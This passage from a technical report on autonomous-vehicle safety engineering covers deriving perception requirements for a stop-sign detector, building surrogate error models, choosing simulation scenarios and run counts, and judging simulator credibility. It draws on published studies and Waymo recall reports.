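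A threshold derived in this way is only as reliable as the error model behind it, so the safety case should state both. A later team that measures longer runs of misses than the model assumes will then know that the threshold no longer holds.

The large differences between the columns also suggest that the detection rate is the wrong quantity to limit. Piazzoni and colleagues found something similar when they simulated a car following another vehicle to a red light. They used a Markov model for missed detections, varied the share of time the car detected the vehicle and the length of the gaps in detection, and ran each combination at least 30 times. More frequent detection reduced collisions only up to a rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps mattered much more, and with short enough gaps the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

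This result does not hold in every scenario. In another, a pedestrian walked across the car's path, and the simulated perception detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes failed to identify them as the same person as before. When this happened in nearly half of frames, Apollo couldn't estimate the pedestrian's speed and didn't brake. Frequent short interruptions were harmless when the other vehicle was already in the car's path, but dangerous when the car had to predict where someone was going. Varying the threshold in only one of these scenarios would therefore have led to the wrong requirement for the other.

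### Rewriting SR1

No practical pooled rate makes the car safe under the worst pattern, so the wording of SR1 has to change. It could instead limit the misses for each sign. If the detector misses at most 4 of the first 15 frames for any sign, the other 11 must include at least three detections in a row. A 73% detection rate for every sign is therefore safer than a 95% rate over all signs together.

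Even this is stricter than necessary, since a detector that found the sign in the first three frames and missed the next 12 would fail the test, although the car would already be braking. Working backwards from the unsafe outcome can give a more exact requirement. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) automates this for systems that can be modelled with a finite number of states.

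In their method, the engineer models the controller and the vehicle's movement, but not the camera or the network, and checks that they are safe with perfect perception. The program then marks the states in which the safety requirement fails and works backwards to mark every earlier state from which no perception output could prevent that failure. It removes all output sequences that can lead to a marked state. The remaining sequences form the weakest sufficient requirement. The system is safe with any perception component that keeps to these sequences, but can be unsafe with one that departs from them.

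For the stop sign, the same reasoning is short enough to do by hand. The car must begin to brake at 50 metres or earlier, and it begins after three detections in a row. On a wet road it needs 60 metres. A better version of SR1 would therefore be:

*For each stop sign on the planned path, report the sign in its correct location in at least three consecutive frames before the car is within 60 metres of it. The probability of failing to do so must be below 10 in a million per sign.*

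The worst pattern can't satisfy this version, because a detector that misses every third frame never produces three detections in a row. The figure of 10 in a million is only an example, but like the number Paterson and colleagues started from, it is an acceptable probability of missing any single sign. Converting that probability into a frame rate for the original SR1 lost information.

The new wording has to change whenever the braking distance or the decision component's logic changes, but it does make that dependence visible. Testers will also need video of whole approaches, and each approach counts as one test, however many frames it contains.

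Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that a large network with a real camera will always satisfy a requirement derived by their method. They suggest using the requirement to train and test the network and to monitor its outputs during operation. A monitor has access only to the network's outputs, not the true state of the world, so it has to block some sequences that would have been safe.

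### Calculating the probability of failure directly

A simulation samples only some of the possible patterns of errors, so it may miss rare failures. If the system has few enough states, a program can instead add up the probabilities of every possible sequence of events.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) for an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. The researchers simplified these estimates to five positions and three headings. They then replaced the camera and network with a table of probabilities, which they calculated by counting the network's estimates on 11,108 images.

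For example, 7,035 of the images show the aircraft heading straight. The network classified 67.5% of these as straight, 30.4% as left and 2.1% as right. At each step, the surrogate draws an answer from these probabilities and the controller responds to it. When the aircraft is on the centreline and heading straight, the published probabilities imply that the controller keeps it straight in about 61% of steps. In more than 4% of steps, it does so because two mistakes cancel out: the network places the aircraft to the right but reports that it is heading left, so the controller does not turn. These steps would count as errors when measuring the network's accuracy, although the aircraft behaves correctly.

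A program called PRISM then calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn by more than 35 degrees. The calculation took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. However, the table's probabilities are estimates from a limited number of images. When the researchers included this uncertainty, they could calculate results for only four steps within two hours.

They also tested a guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. It accepted 82% of the images, and on these the network judged the heading correctly 76% of the time, compared with 70% without the guard. Both kinds of failure became less likely. If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after repeated rejections. The calculated probability of aborting is very low, but the calculation treats each new image as an independent draw. On a dark taxiway, a second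 image taken a moment after a rejected one will probably be rejected too, so the system may abort far more often than calculated.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) dealt with part of this problem by using separate error models for the same network in bright and dark conditions. The network identified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline over 40 steps, assuming the least favourable starting distribution that gave it at least a 90% chance of being centred and straight.

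| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| One error model for all images | 0.307 |

The single error model overstates the risk in bright conditions by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark by almost half. A team that relied on this model might reject a system that is fairly safe by day and would have no reason to restrict the system at night. Watson and colleagues also derived a limit on the probability of failure when nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance. If the probability of failure in any one stretch is at most *e*, and each stretch ends in a position from which the same limit holds for the next, then the probability of failure over *k* stretches is at most 1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*. With a 1% limit per stretch, the limit for 20 stretches is about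 18%.

Both analyses test a particular network. To test a requirement, engineers would have to replace the measured probabilities with the worst ones that the requirement permits. For example, the requirement might be a heading accuracy of 70%, which is almost exactly TaxiNet's accuracy. Of the 1,972 images in which the aircraft is heading right, the network classified 744 as straight and 211 as left. Classifying them as left is more dangerous, because the controller may then turn the aircraft even further right and past the 35-degree limit. A network that classified all 955 misclassified images as left would have the same accuracy, but it would make the more dangerous error in 48% of the images with a right heading instead of 11%.

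### Errors that no detector would make

It is hard to imagine a detector that misses exactly every third frame at 40% of signs and is perfect at all the others. If a requirement fails only under such a pattern, the engineers have learned something about its wording but little about the risk on the road. They shouldn't respond by requiring a detection rate of 99.9999%, which could be very expensive and might be impossible to demonstrate.

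Rewriting the requirement usually takes less work. The revised SR1 excludes the pattern whether or not a detector would produce it, so the team doesn't have to judge how realistic the pattern is. If the team can't find such wording, it can exclude the pattern from the simulation, but it then needs evidence that the pattern won't occur and should record that assumption in the safety case.

That evidence can be weaker than it looks. A table in Păsăreanu and colleagues' paper shows that TaxiNet confused the left and right sides of the centreline in eight of 11,108 images, although they write that it does not mistake left for right and suggest that a formal proof could rule such errors out. These errors are rare, but a surrogate that never made them would perform better than the real network on what may be its most dangerous kind of error.

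A surrogate can also understate the real system's errors because its designers left out a type of error. The fitted model in *PEM* never produces false detections, since it only alters objects that exist. Piazzoni and colleagues name the need to define every error explicitly as the main limitation of their approach. With such a surrogate, the stop-sign car would never brake for a nonexistent sign, and SR2 would pass whatever its threshold. Piazzoni and colleagues consider an error model valid only if the car behaves as it would with the real perception system. When the model comes from real data, checking this fully requires physical tests.

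When a surrogate is set from a requirement, there is no real detector to compare it with. The engineers can still check its parts, for instance by comparing its runs of misses with those of several existing detectors. If all of those detectors have longer runs, the surrogate is too optimistic.

### Requirements too vague to simulate

To build a surrogate, an engineer has to turn each requirement into instructions for making errors. Some requirements can be translated almost directly. Hawkins and colleagues, for example, require the model to place a feature within 5 pixels of its true position, so the surrogate can move every feature by 5 pixels in the most harmful direction. But another of their example requirements is that the model must identify a person "irrespective of their pose". This requirement doesn't specify how many people the model may miss, or whether it may miss more of those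 who are crouching, so the engineer has no error rate to use.

MLR1 has a number but is still ambiguous. In the earlier examples, one detector missed 10% of signs and another made false reports, and both only just met the requirement. The engineer would have to simulate both and many detectors in between.

The team can therefore use this kind of validation to reject a vague requirement, but can hardly use it to accept one. To reject MLR1, they need only one detector that meets it and makes the car unsafe. The detector that misses 10% of signs is an example, because the car brakes too late for 80% of signs if the misses fall on every third useful frame. To accept MLR1, they would have to show that every detector that meets it is safe, and its wording leaves too many possibilities to try.

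Trying to build the surrogate is useful even if the attempt fails, because the programmer has to work out what the requirement means. They have to enter a value for a phrase like "irrespective of their pose", which a reviewer can read without noticing that it is unclear. Teams could therefore write the surrogate while the requirements are still in draft.

### Driving models without a separate detector

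The procedure needs a point between perception and planning where the errors can be added. An end-to-end driving model may not have one, because a single network turns camera images directly into a planned path or into steering and braking commands.

Vision-language-action models are a recent example, taking in camera images and instructions in ordinary language and producing driving actions and written explanations. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for SimLingo, one such model, which drives in the CARLA simulator. For their hazard analysis, they listed functions of the whole system, such as reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and combined them with nine driving situations, such as changing lanes or being at an intersection. One of the functions, processing information from the camera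 properly, has no measurable limit from which an engineer could build a surrogate.

The same gap would arise in any safety case where nothing in the model reports stop signs, because a requirement such as SR1 would have no output to refer to. The team could instead require the model to begin braking at least 60 metres before each sign. This is measurable, and a surrogate could brake as late as the requirement allows. But the requirement is so close to the one on the whole car that the simulation would reveal little beyond the stopping distance. Most of the difficulty would then be in verification, where the team has to show that the trained model brakes in time.

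Some driving models output a list of detected objects before they plan a path, and engineers could add errors to this list. The results would be hard to interpret if the planner also used other information from inside the network. The surrogate might delete a stop sign from the list while the planner still received traces of it, and the car would stop for a sign it had supposedly missed. To rule this out, the team would have to show that the planner gets information about the sign only from the list.

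The written explanations don't solve the problem either. A model could output that the car is stopping for a sign while the car keeps driving, or stop the car correctly and output the wrong reason. Adding errors to the explanation would not affect the car unless the explanation controls the braking.

A manufacturer could keep a separate stop-sign detector alongside the end-to-end model and let the detector apply the brakes. SR1 would then apply to the detector, and a surrogate could replace it in the simulation. The rest of the car would include the end-to-end model, so the team would also have to simulate what happens when the detector and the model disagree.

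## Choosing the operational scenarios and the number of runs

Simulation can reveal failures only in the situations it includes. In the earlier stop-sign calculation, the road was straight, the sign was visible from 80 metres, and independent misses made the car brake too late for 7 signs in a million. If a bend hides the sign until the car is 60 metres away, 5 useful frames remain instead of 15, and the same car brakes too late for about 57,000 signs in a million. If one approach in a hundred has such a bend, the overall figure is close to 600 in a million, but a team that simulated only straight roads would still calculate 7.

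### Where scenarios come from

Teams usually start from the operational design domain, which specifies conditions but not events. A team using it would know to simulate heavy rain, but not a van parking in front of a sign. Hazard analysis adds events, including some that have never happened, but only those the analysts think of.

Accident records prove that an event can happen, but most describe the mistakes of human drivers, and a detector makes different ones. A driver may run a stop sign because they are tired or on the phone, while a detector might miss a clean, well-lit sign because it has a sticker on it.

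Recordings of everyday driving are the best source for how often each situation occurs, but they are least reliable for rare situations. If a situation occurs once in 100,000 approaches, a log of 50,000 approaches has a 61% chance of not containing it. Experts can add situations they know to be missing, but this has the same limits as any expert review.

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes how assessors can draw on all of these through scenario databases. Organisations usually collect their scenarios in one region or country and store them in their own format, so European research projects are building a common interface for searching several databases at once. This matters for stop signs because a European database would contain few of the four-way stops common in the United States. The paper also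 recommends testing ordinary scenarios alongside difficult ones to find out how the system performs across its whole operational design domain.

### From a sentence to a single run

Scenarios usually start as sentences, but a simulator needs numbers, so researchers describe scenarios at several levels. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) traces these levels to the PEGASUS research project. A functional scenario describes the events in words. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, each with a range. A concrete scenario has a single value for every parameter. Some researchers add an abstract level between the functional and the logical. According to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025), the functional level emerged because people needed readable descriptions, the concrete level because simulators needed exact traffic situations, and the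 logical level because it allowed testers to sample many concrete scenarios from one description.

| Level | Example for the stop-sign car |
|---|---|
| Functional | In rain, the car approaches a junction just after a bend, where a hedge partly hides the stop sign and another car follows closely |
| Logical | Speed 10 to 20 metres per second; sign first visible at 40 to 80 metres; 0 to 50% of the sign hidden; other car 0.5 to 3 seconds behind |
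| Concrete | Speed 18 metres per second; sign first visible at 62 metres; 35% hidden; other car 1.2 seconds behind |

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that only a concrete scenario can be run. A continuous range of parameter values contains infinitely many concrete scenarios. To turn a concrete scenario into a test, engineers must also add the expected behaviour. In this example, the car should stop at the line without braking so hard that the car behind hits it.

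The limits of each parameter's range matter as much as the list of scenarios. If the range for the distance at which the sign becomes visible starts at 60 metres, no run will include a sign that becomes visible at 45 metres, although the functional scenario seems to cover it. Each parameter must also have an effect in the simulation. With a surrogate component, rain does not change the detections unless the error model depends on rain, so a run labelled "heavy rain" may differ from a dry one only in the braking distance.

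In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) automated part of this translation. Their hazard analysis produces a structured description of the scenario type, road users, conditions, triggering event and parameter ranges. A language model then writes the program that runs the scenario in the CARLA simulator. Of 200 generated scenarios, 94.2% had correct syntax, 91.5% matched the description and 89.3% were complete. A mismatched scenario is more dangerous than a program that crashes, because the team may record a hazard as tested after simulating something else.

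### Grids, random samples and searches

To choose concrete scenarios from the ranges, a team can divide each range into steps and run every combination. This grid includes rare combinations as well as common ones, but it grows quickly. MLR2's conditions already make 1,728 combinations, and adding five speeds and four visibility distances raises that to 34,560. Running each combination once also gives only weak evidence about any one of them. At the 60-metre bend, the car would pass 94% of runs, so the team would need about 50 runs of that combination to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

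A random sample draws parameter values as often as they occur in real driving, so the share of runs that fail estimates the real failure rate. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) takes this approach. It estimates the probability, in normal traffic, that a measure such as the shortest time to collision falls below a safe threshold, rather than requiring the car to be safe in every possible situation. The disadvantage is that random sampling can require many runs. According to *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019), estimating a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 with a relative error of 1% takes 10 million runs.

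A search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. For the stop-sign car, a program could start with a sign visible from 80 metres and keep changing the parameters to leave the car less room to stop. It would probably find the bend quickly. If 200 of its 500 runs failed, that 40% would not measure the car's failure rate, because the program chose runs that were likely to fail. The engineers would have a scenario that reproduces the failure, but they would still have to find out how often such bends occur.

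| Method | What a failure supports | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | The car can fail in that combination | The car passed the runs in each listed combination |
| Random sample at real frequencies | An estimate of the failure rate | An upper bound on the failure rate |
| Search | The car can fail, and engineers can reproduce how | This search found nothing in the runs it had |

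### How many clean runs are enough?

If a car fails with probability *p* in each run, the chance that it passes all *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is below 5% when *p* is above about 3/*n*. So if a team sees no failures in *n* runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

To support a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 runs, a team therefore needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. The revised SR1 allows 10 failures per million signs, which requires 300,000 failure-free approaches. At about four seconds each, these amount to some 330 hours of simulated driving. The lane-centring car from the earlier case study has a limit of 10 failures per billion hours (10^-8 per hour), which requires about 300 million failure-free hours, or 34,000 years. A thousand simulators running at ten times real speed would need more than three years to complete them.

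A car that meets its limit can still fail this test. With a true rate of 7 in a million, the stop-sign car is within the limit of 10, but it has an 88% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 approaches. The team may then continue testing and calculate a new bound that allows for the failures, but it would need about 3 million approaches to have an even chance of showing that the rate is below 10 in a million. The team must set the rule for continuing before testing starts. If it corrects the software after a failure, it has a new system and should start counting again.

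The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and represent real driving. Teams often violate independence by making many variations of a few recorded scenes. Suppose 30,000 runs come from 300 junctions, with 100 combinations of speed and weather at each. If some feature of a junction, such as a faded sign, determines whether the car stops, all 100 runs there pass or fail together. The team has then tested only 300 independent cases, and its upper bound is 1 in 100.

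Runs at the same junction are usually only somewhat alike. Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation *r*, which is 0 when runs at the same junction are no more alike than runs at different junctions, and 1 when they always have the same result. To estimate the equivalent number of independent runs, they commonly divide the total number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per junction.

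| Correlation within a junction | Equivalent number of independent runs | Approximate upper bound after 30,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 15,100 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,750 | 1 in 900 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice, makes the bound eleven times weaker. The team can't detect the correlation from the results of a clean series, because every run has the same result. It could estimate the correlation from something that varies, such as the distance left between the car and the line. More variations of the same junctions would barely help, so the team should focus on adding new junctions.

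### Making rare failures more common

A team can avoid simulating millions of uneventful hours if it knows how often each dangerous situation arises. Op den Camp and de Gelder multiply the frequency of each scenario by the probability of a crash in it and the severity of the consequences, then add up the results. Suppose the lane-centring car can fail in only one situation, which arises once in 1,000 hours. To keep its failure rate below 10^-8 per hour, the car must fail in fewer than 1 in 100,000 such situations, and 300,000 simulated runs without a failure would be enough to support that. This calculation holds only if the team is right that no other situation is dangerous.

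Importance sampling applies the same idea to a random sample. The team includes dangerous situations more often than they really occur, then corrects the result for the difference. Suppose the 60-metre bend occurs in 1 approach in 1,000. A sample of 10,000 approaches at real frequencies would include about 10 bends, and slightly more than half of such samples would contain no failures. The team therefore puts the bend in 5,000 of the 10,000 runs, and the car fails in about 284 of them.

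Uncorrected, this would be a failure rate of 2.8%. The team corrects this by multiplying each result by a weight, the real frequency of the situation divided by its frequency in the sample. For a bend, the weight is 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. The failures therefore count as 284 × 0.002 = 0.57, and dividing by 10,000 runs gives 57 failures per million runs, the correct contribution from bends. At real frequencies, the team would have needed about 5 million runs to see as many failures on bends.

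*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) gives the general formula and shows that the corrected estimate is unbiased. This holds only if the sample includes every kind of situation that occurs in real driving and the weights use the real frequencies. If the bend actually occurs in 3 approaches in 1,000, the true figure is 171 in a million, and running more simulations would not reveal the mistake.

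The car will probably pass all of the other 5,000 runs, which are on straight roads, since it fails for only 7 signs in a million there. But by the 3/*n* rule, 5,000 clean runs only support an upper bound of 600 in a million. A single failure among them would have a weight of almost 2 and add about 200 in a million to the estimate. The figure of 57 is therefore a good estimate for bends but provides almost no information about straight roads. Importance sampling is most useful when a team already knows where its system is likely to fail, and a search is a good way to find those conditions.

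### What coverage measures count

Teams also report coverage, the share of a list that they have tested. The meaning of a coverage figure depends on what they count. Chandra Shekar and Arab ran more than 1,000 scenarios in which a pedestrian or cyclist crosses in front of a car. They divided the car's speed into 7 steps, the other person's speed into 5, the angle of approach into 8, the initial distance into 9 and the time of appearance into 6. They tested every step of every parameter and report 100% coverage of the parameter space.

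The steps make 15,120 combinations, of which 1,000 runs can cover at most 7%. Nine well-chosen runs could include every step of every parameter, and so score 100% on this measure, because no parameter has more than nine steps. Chandra Shekar and Arab also report that they tested 87% of the combinations they had identified as critical, which is more informative. The parameter ranges limit the tests too, since the fastest pedestrian or cyclist moves at 2.5 metres per second (9 km/h), and many children can run faster than that.

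Situation coverage, an approach developed at the University of York, counts combinations of conditions in the system's surroundings. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) uses it to work out robustness requirements rather than to generate test cases. The paper starts from an existing list of thirty factors that degrade a camera's images and sorts the relevant ones into five groups. Experts would give each factor a few states and rule out impossible combinations. For example, a lens could have no scratches, tolerable scratches or scratches that impair detection.

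| Group | Examples | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between individual cameras | Misalignment, impure lens | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics, loosening by vibration | 36 |
| Usage | Dirt, scratches, impact | 108 |
| Environment | Low light, extreme temperature | 12 |
| Interaction with the rest of the car | Windscreen distortion, unstable power supply | 24 |

Each combination becomes a condition under which the detector must still meet its performance requirement. This clearly improves on MLR2, which leaves out dirt on the lens and doesn't specify whether its conditions apply together. The paper is a position paper with illustrative expert input, so it does not yet show that the resulting requirements make a car safer.

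The five grids contain 252 combinations in total, but they combine factors only within a group. A scratched lens is a usage factor and low light is an environment factor, so no row contains both. Yet the two interact, because scratches scatter light from oncoming headlights, which matters at night. Combining all the groups would give about 81 million rows. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most critical combinations to future work.

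They also exclude factors that only lower the frame rate or cause dropped frames, because these don't change the content of an image. Such factors are important for the stop-sign car because at 5 frames per second instead of 10, it would have only 7 useful frames before a sign and would still need three detections in a row. The underlying list also omits reflections that make a nonexistent object appear, which are the subject of SR2.

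A grid normally treats each situation separately, but a car may be most at risk when one situation changes into another. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025) add these changes to a grid for a warehouse vehicle. The grid has 16 situations, defined by whether the vehicle is passing through a door and whether an obstacle, a person or another vehicle is present. They use tests to estimate the probability of moving from each situation to another or to a failure, and the model checker PRISM to calculate the risk. In their example, the chance of failure in one step is 1% when nothing is nearby and 7% when a person is present. These rates would be unacceptably high in a real warehouse, so they are best read as a demonstration.

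Proma and colleagues drop any situation that does not occur during testing and acknowledge that this may remove rare but dangerous ones. Even if testing covered all 16 situations, it would show little about people, because the single condition "person present" includes both someone standing by a shelf and someone stepping backwards into the vehicle's path.

### Accidents outside the list

In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. A scenario list built around avoiding collisions could include both impacts, but if every run ended at the collision, adding more runs would not show what the car did next.

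Recent recalls of Waymo's robotaxis raise similar questions. (A recall here is the correction of a safety defect, in this case in software, not the metric used for detectors.) In spring 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after one entered a flooded road in San Antonio, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes how, on higher-speed roads, the car might slow but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to cross.

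The car had therefore detected the water, so a stricter detection requirement would not have helped. The fault also involved a combination of flooding and a fast road. A measure that counts each parameter separately would show full coverage even if a team had tested floods only on slow roads and fast roads only in dry conditions. It is not public whether Waymo had done this, so the recall can't prove that the scenario was missing from its list. Waymo responded in part by tightening its weather restrictions, which narrows the operational design domain until the software can handle the situation.

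Another recall resembles the stop-sign example. A US school bus has a stop sign on an arm that swings out while children get on and off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo vehicles that stopped or were stopping for a bus and then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted the arm. A simulation that recorded a pass as soon as the car stopped would have missed this failure. SR1 doesn't cover it either, because it requires the detector to find a sign on the approach but sets no condition for driving off.

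The correction may not have worked either. Waymo finished updating its vehicles in November 2025, but NHTSA later opened an investigation because most of the incidents had occurred after that date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin from January 2026. Engineers can add a known failure to the scenario list, but they also have to add the full range of similar situations, and one recorded incident doesn't show how wide that range is.

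In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026) that could drive at speed into motorway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one cause was that the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards. Testing construction zones and other hazards in separate scenarios would not reveal such a conflict.

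The dates also illustrate the problem of clustered runs. The Washington Times (2026) lists one event in the Phoenix area on 11 April, five there on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. All thirteen failures fell on three days, which suggests that many of the cars met the same road layout and made the same mistake. For the same reason, a thousand cars passing safely through one construction zone provide little more evidence than the first few.

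### Generating scenarios with language models

Language models could provide situations that engineers haven't listed, since the models' training text describes far more events than any one team has seen. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, tested whether such models can find unusual scenarios that make a system fail. The system under test was a simulated robot in a circular room, trained to visit numbered tiles in ascending order without hitting obstacles.

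One language model proposes a layout of tiles and obstacles, and a second criticises it so that the first can revise it. The simulator runs the layout, and the program uses the results to prompt for either variations of a layout that caused trouble or something new. Both models run on a laptop. Hodge and colleagues generated 512 layouts this way and 512 with each of two random methods, and ran every layout 50 times because the robot's actions are partly random. This made 25,600 runs per method but only 512 different layouts. The number of layouts matters more for estimating how the robot copes with new rooms.

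The robot completed fewer runs and had more collisions in the language models' layouts than in the random ones. In the worst layout, a dense cluster of obstacles near the start led to 89 collisions and 15 timeouts in 50 runs. Hodge and colleagues found from the results that the robot couldn't tell when it was boxed in and that its lack of a rear-facing sensor caused problems when it had to reverse.

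Part of this advantage may come from fuller rooms. The language models' layouts usually had 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the most allowed, and sometimes exceeded the limit on obstacles. The random methods varied the number of tiles from 1 to 20 and started at either 1 or 5 obstacles. A fairer comparison would use random layouts with 10 obstacles and 20 tiles. If those caused as many failures, the language models would have contributed little beyond adding more obstacles and tiles.

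Hodge and colleagues found that the random layouts covered the room better, while the language models tended to produce regular patterns such as circles and blocking lines. They recommend using both methods and state that their framework has no absolute measure of coverage. They also propose grouping the failures by the language model's own descriptions of its layouts. This calls for caution because the descriptions may not match the layouts' effects. A layout described as blocking the most direct routes caused no collisions or timeouts, and a revision described as improving reliability reduced collisions from 144 to 89 but increased timeouts from 2 to 15.

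The failures were new to the team, but all of them were arrangements of tiles and stationary obstacles, because the scenario format allowed nothing else. Hodge and colleagues plan to add moving obstacles. For the stop-sign car, a language model limited to a similar format could find an awkward combination of speed, bend and hedge, but it could include a school bus only if the format had a place for one. Engineers might learn more by first prompting the model for scenarios in words and then checking which ones their simulator can't represent.

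## When a simulation result can be trusted

Even a well-chosen set of scenarios gives the wrong failure rate if the simulator misrepresents something the car depends on. Simulation credibility is the strength of the evidence that a simulator predicts the real system well enough for the decision at hand. AMLAS doesn't require this evidence when engineers validate requirements, so they have to look elsewhere for a procedure, such as the one vehicle regulators have.

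### What has to be accurate

A driving simulation can be wrong about the sensor images, the car's motion, other people's behaviour, the timing of messages between components, or the detector's errors. The table shows the effect of changing one of these at a time. The baseline is the stop-sign car from earlier, which needs 50 metres to stop and brakes too late for 7 signs in a million if the detector's misses are independent.

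| Part of the simulation | How the real world differs from it | Real failures per million signs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor images | Real pictures look different | 7, because the surrogate doesn't use images |
| Vehicle dynamics | The car needs 54 metres to stop | 43 |
| Timing | Detections reach the decision component 0.3 seconds later | 94 |
| Other road users | A lorry hides the sign for the first half second | 590 |
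| Error model | Misses come in runs of five on average | 5,800 |

A surrogate makes images unnecessary, so the argument depends more on the error model. That model has the largest effect in the table and is the hardest part to check before a detector exists.

A simulation of an infusion pump has to model the patient, much as a driving simulation has to model the car. It has to predict how blood pressure changes after a dose, and this response probably varies more between patients than stopping distance does between cars of the same model.

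Timing is easy to overlook because some simulators pause until the car's software responds, so a detector that takes 0.3 seconds to process an image appears to respond instantly. Other simulators keep running, and messages can get lost if the software can't keep up.

### The same tests in two simulators

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues measured how much the choice of simulator affects test results. They connected PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers of pedestrians, to two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They kept the scene simple, with a straight road, no buildings and one pedestrian crossing from the right. In each simulator, a search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed to find dangerous situations.

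Forty searches, each lasting two and a half hours, produced 400 scenarios per simulator, all of them collisions or near misses. PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenarios and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios. The researchers counted these as safety violations.

PreScan and Pro-SiVIC produced almost the same number of violations, but individual scenarios often had different results when the researchers ran them in the other simulator. Only 78 of the 229 violations from PreScan (34%) were also violations in Pro-SiVIC, while 212 of the 236 from Pro-SiVIC (90%) were also violations in PreScan.

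A surrogate would probably not have removed most of this disagreement. Of the 151 PreScan violations that did not recur, PeVi detected the pedestrian in 45. In the other 106, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close enough to count as a near miss. Borg and colleagues conclude that the simulators' motion models can substantially affect the results.

The violations also had different apparent causes in the two simulators. In PreScan, most occurred when the car was travelling faster than 68 km/h, while in Pro-SiVIC, the pedestrian's direction and speed explained most of them. The only consistent finding was that PeVi failed in every scenario with the car at 72 km/h or more. A team using only PreScan might therefore have tightened a requirement on the car's speed, while a team using only Pro-SiVIC might have added one on the pedestrian's direction.

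These figures probably overstate the disagreement in ordinary traffic, because a search looks for situations on the border between a collision and a safe pass, where a small difference in motion changes the result. The simulators also date from 2018 and 2019.

The experiment also had a timing problem. Pro-SiVIC sent a message every 40 milliseconds, and PeVi missed about one in five. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times, used the most frequent result and found that the losses made no difference. Such losses would affect the stop-sign car more. If it lost every fifth frame and the decision component counted only the frames it received, the car would have 12 useful frames instead of 15 and would brake too late for 94 signs in a million instead of 7.

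Later work has used several simulators at once. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) combines two general-purpose simulators to test a lane-keeping system and prioritizes failures that occur in both. The combination predicted failures on a digital twin, a simulated counterpart of a specific vehicle, better than either simulator alone. But a digital twin is also a simulation, so the result doesn't show how well the combination predicts real driving. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) is also based on the idea that a result is more reliable if the simulators agree.

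This rule helps developers avoid false alarms, but a safety team shouldn't dismiss a failure because only one simulator shows it. In the PeVi experiment, that would have meant ignoring 151 of the 229 PreScan violations without knowing which simulator was right.

Physical driving can settle such a disagreement. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella compared a small physical car with its digital twin and found that only some test results carried over to the physical car, even though the twin was faithful.

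### Repeated runs that disagree

A simulated test can also pass in some runs and fail in others although nobody has changed anything. Developers call such a test flaky. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), between 1% and 5% of simulated driving tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure. Osikowicz and colleagues later found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). The causes included bugs in the simulator and its use of a rendering engine. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also lists as causes physics calculations and concurrency, in which several processes run at once and may finish in a different order each time.

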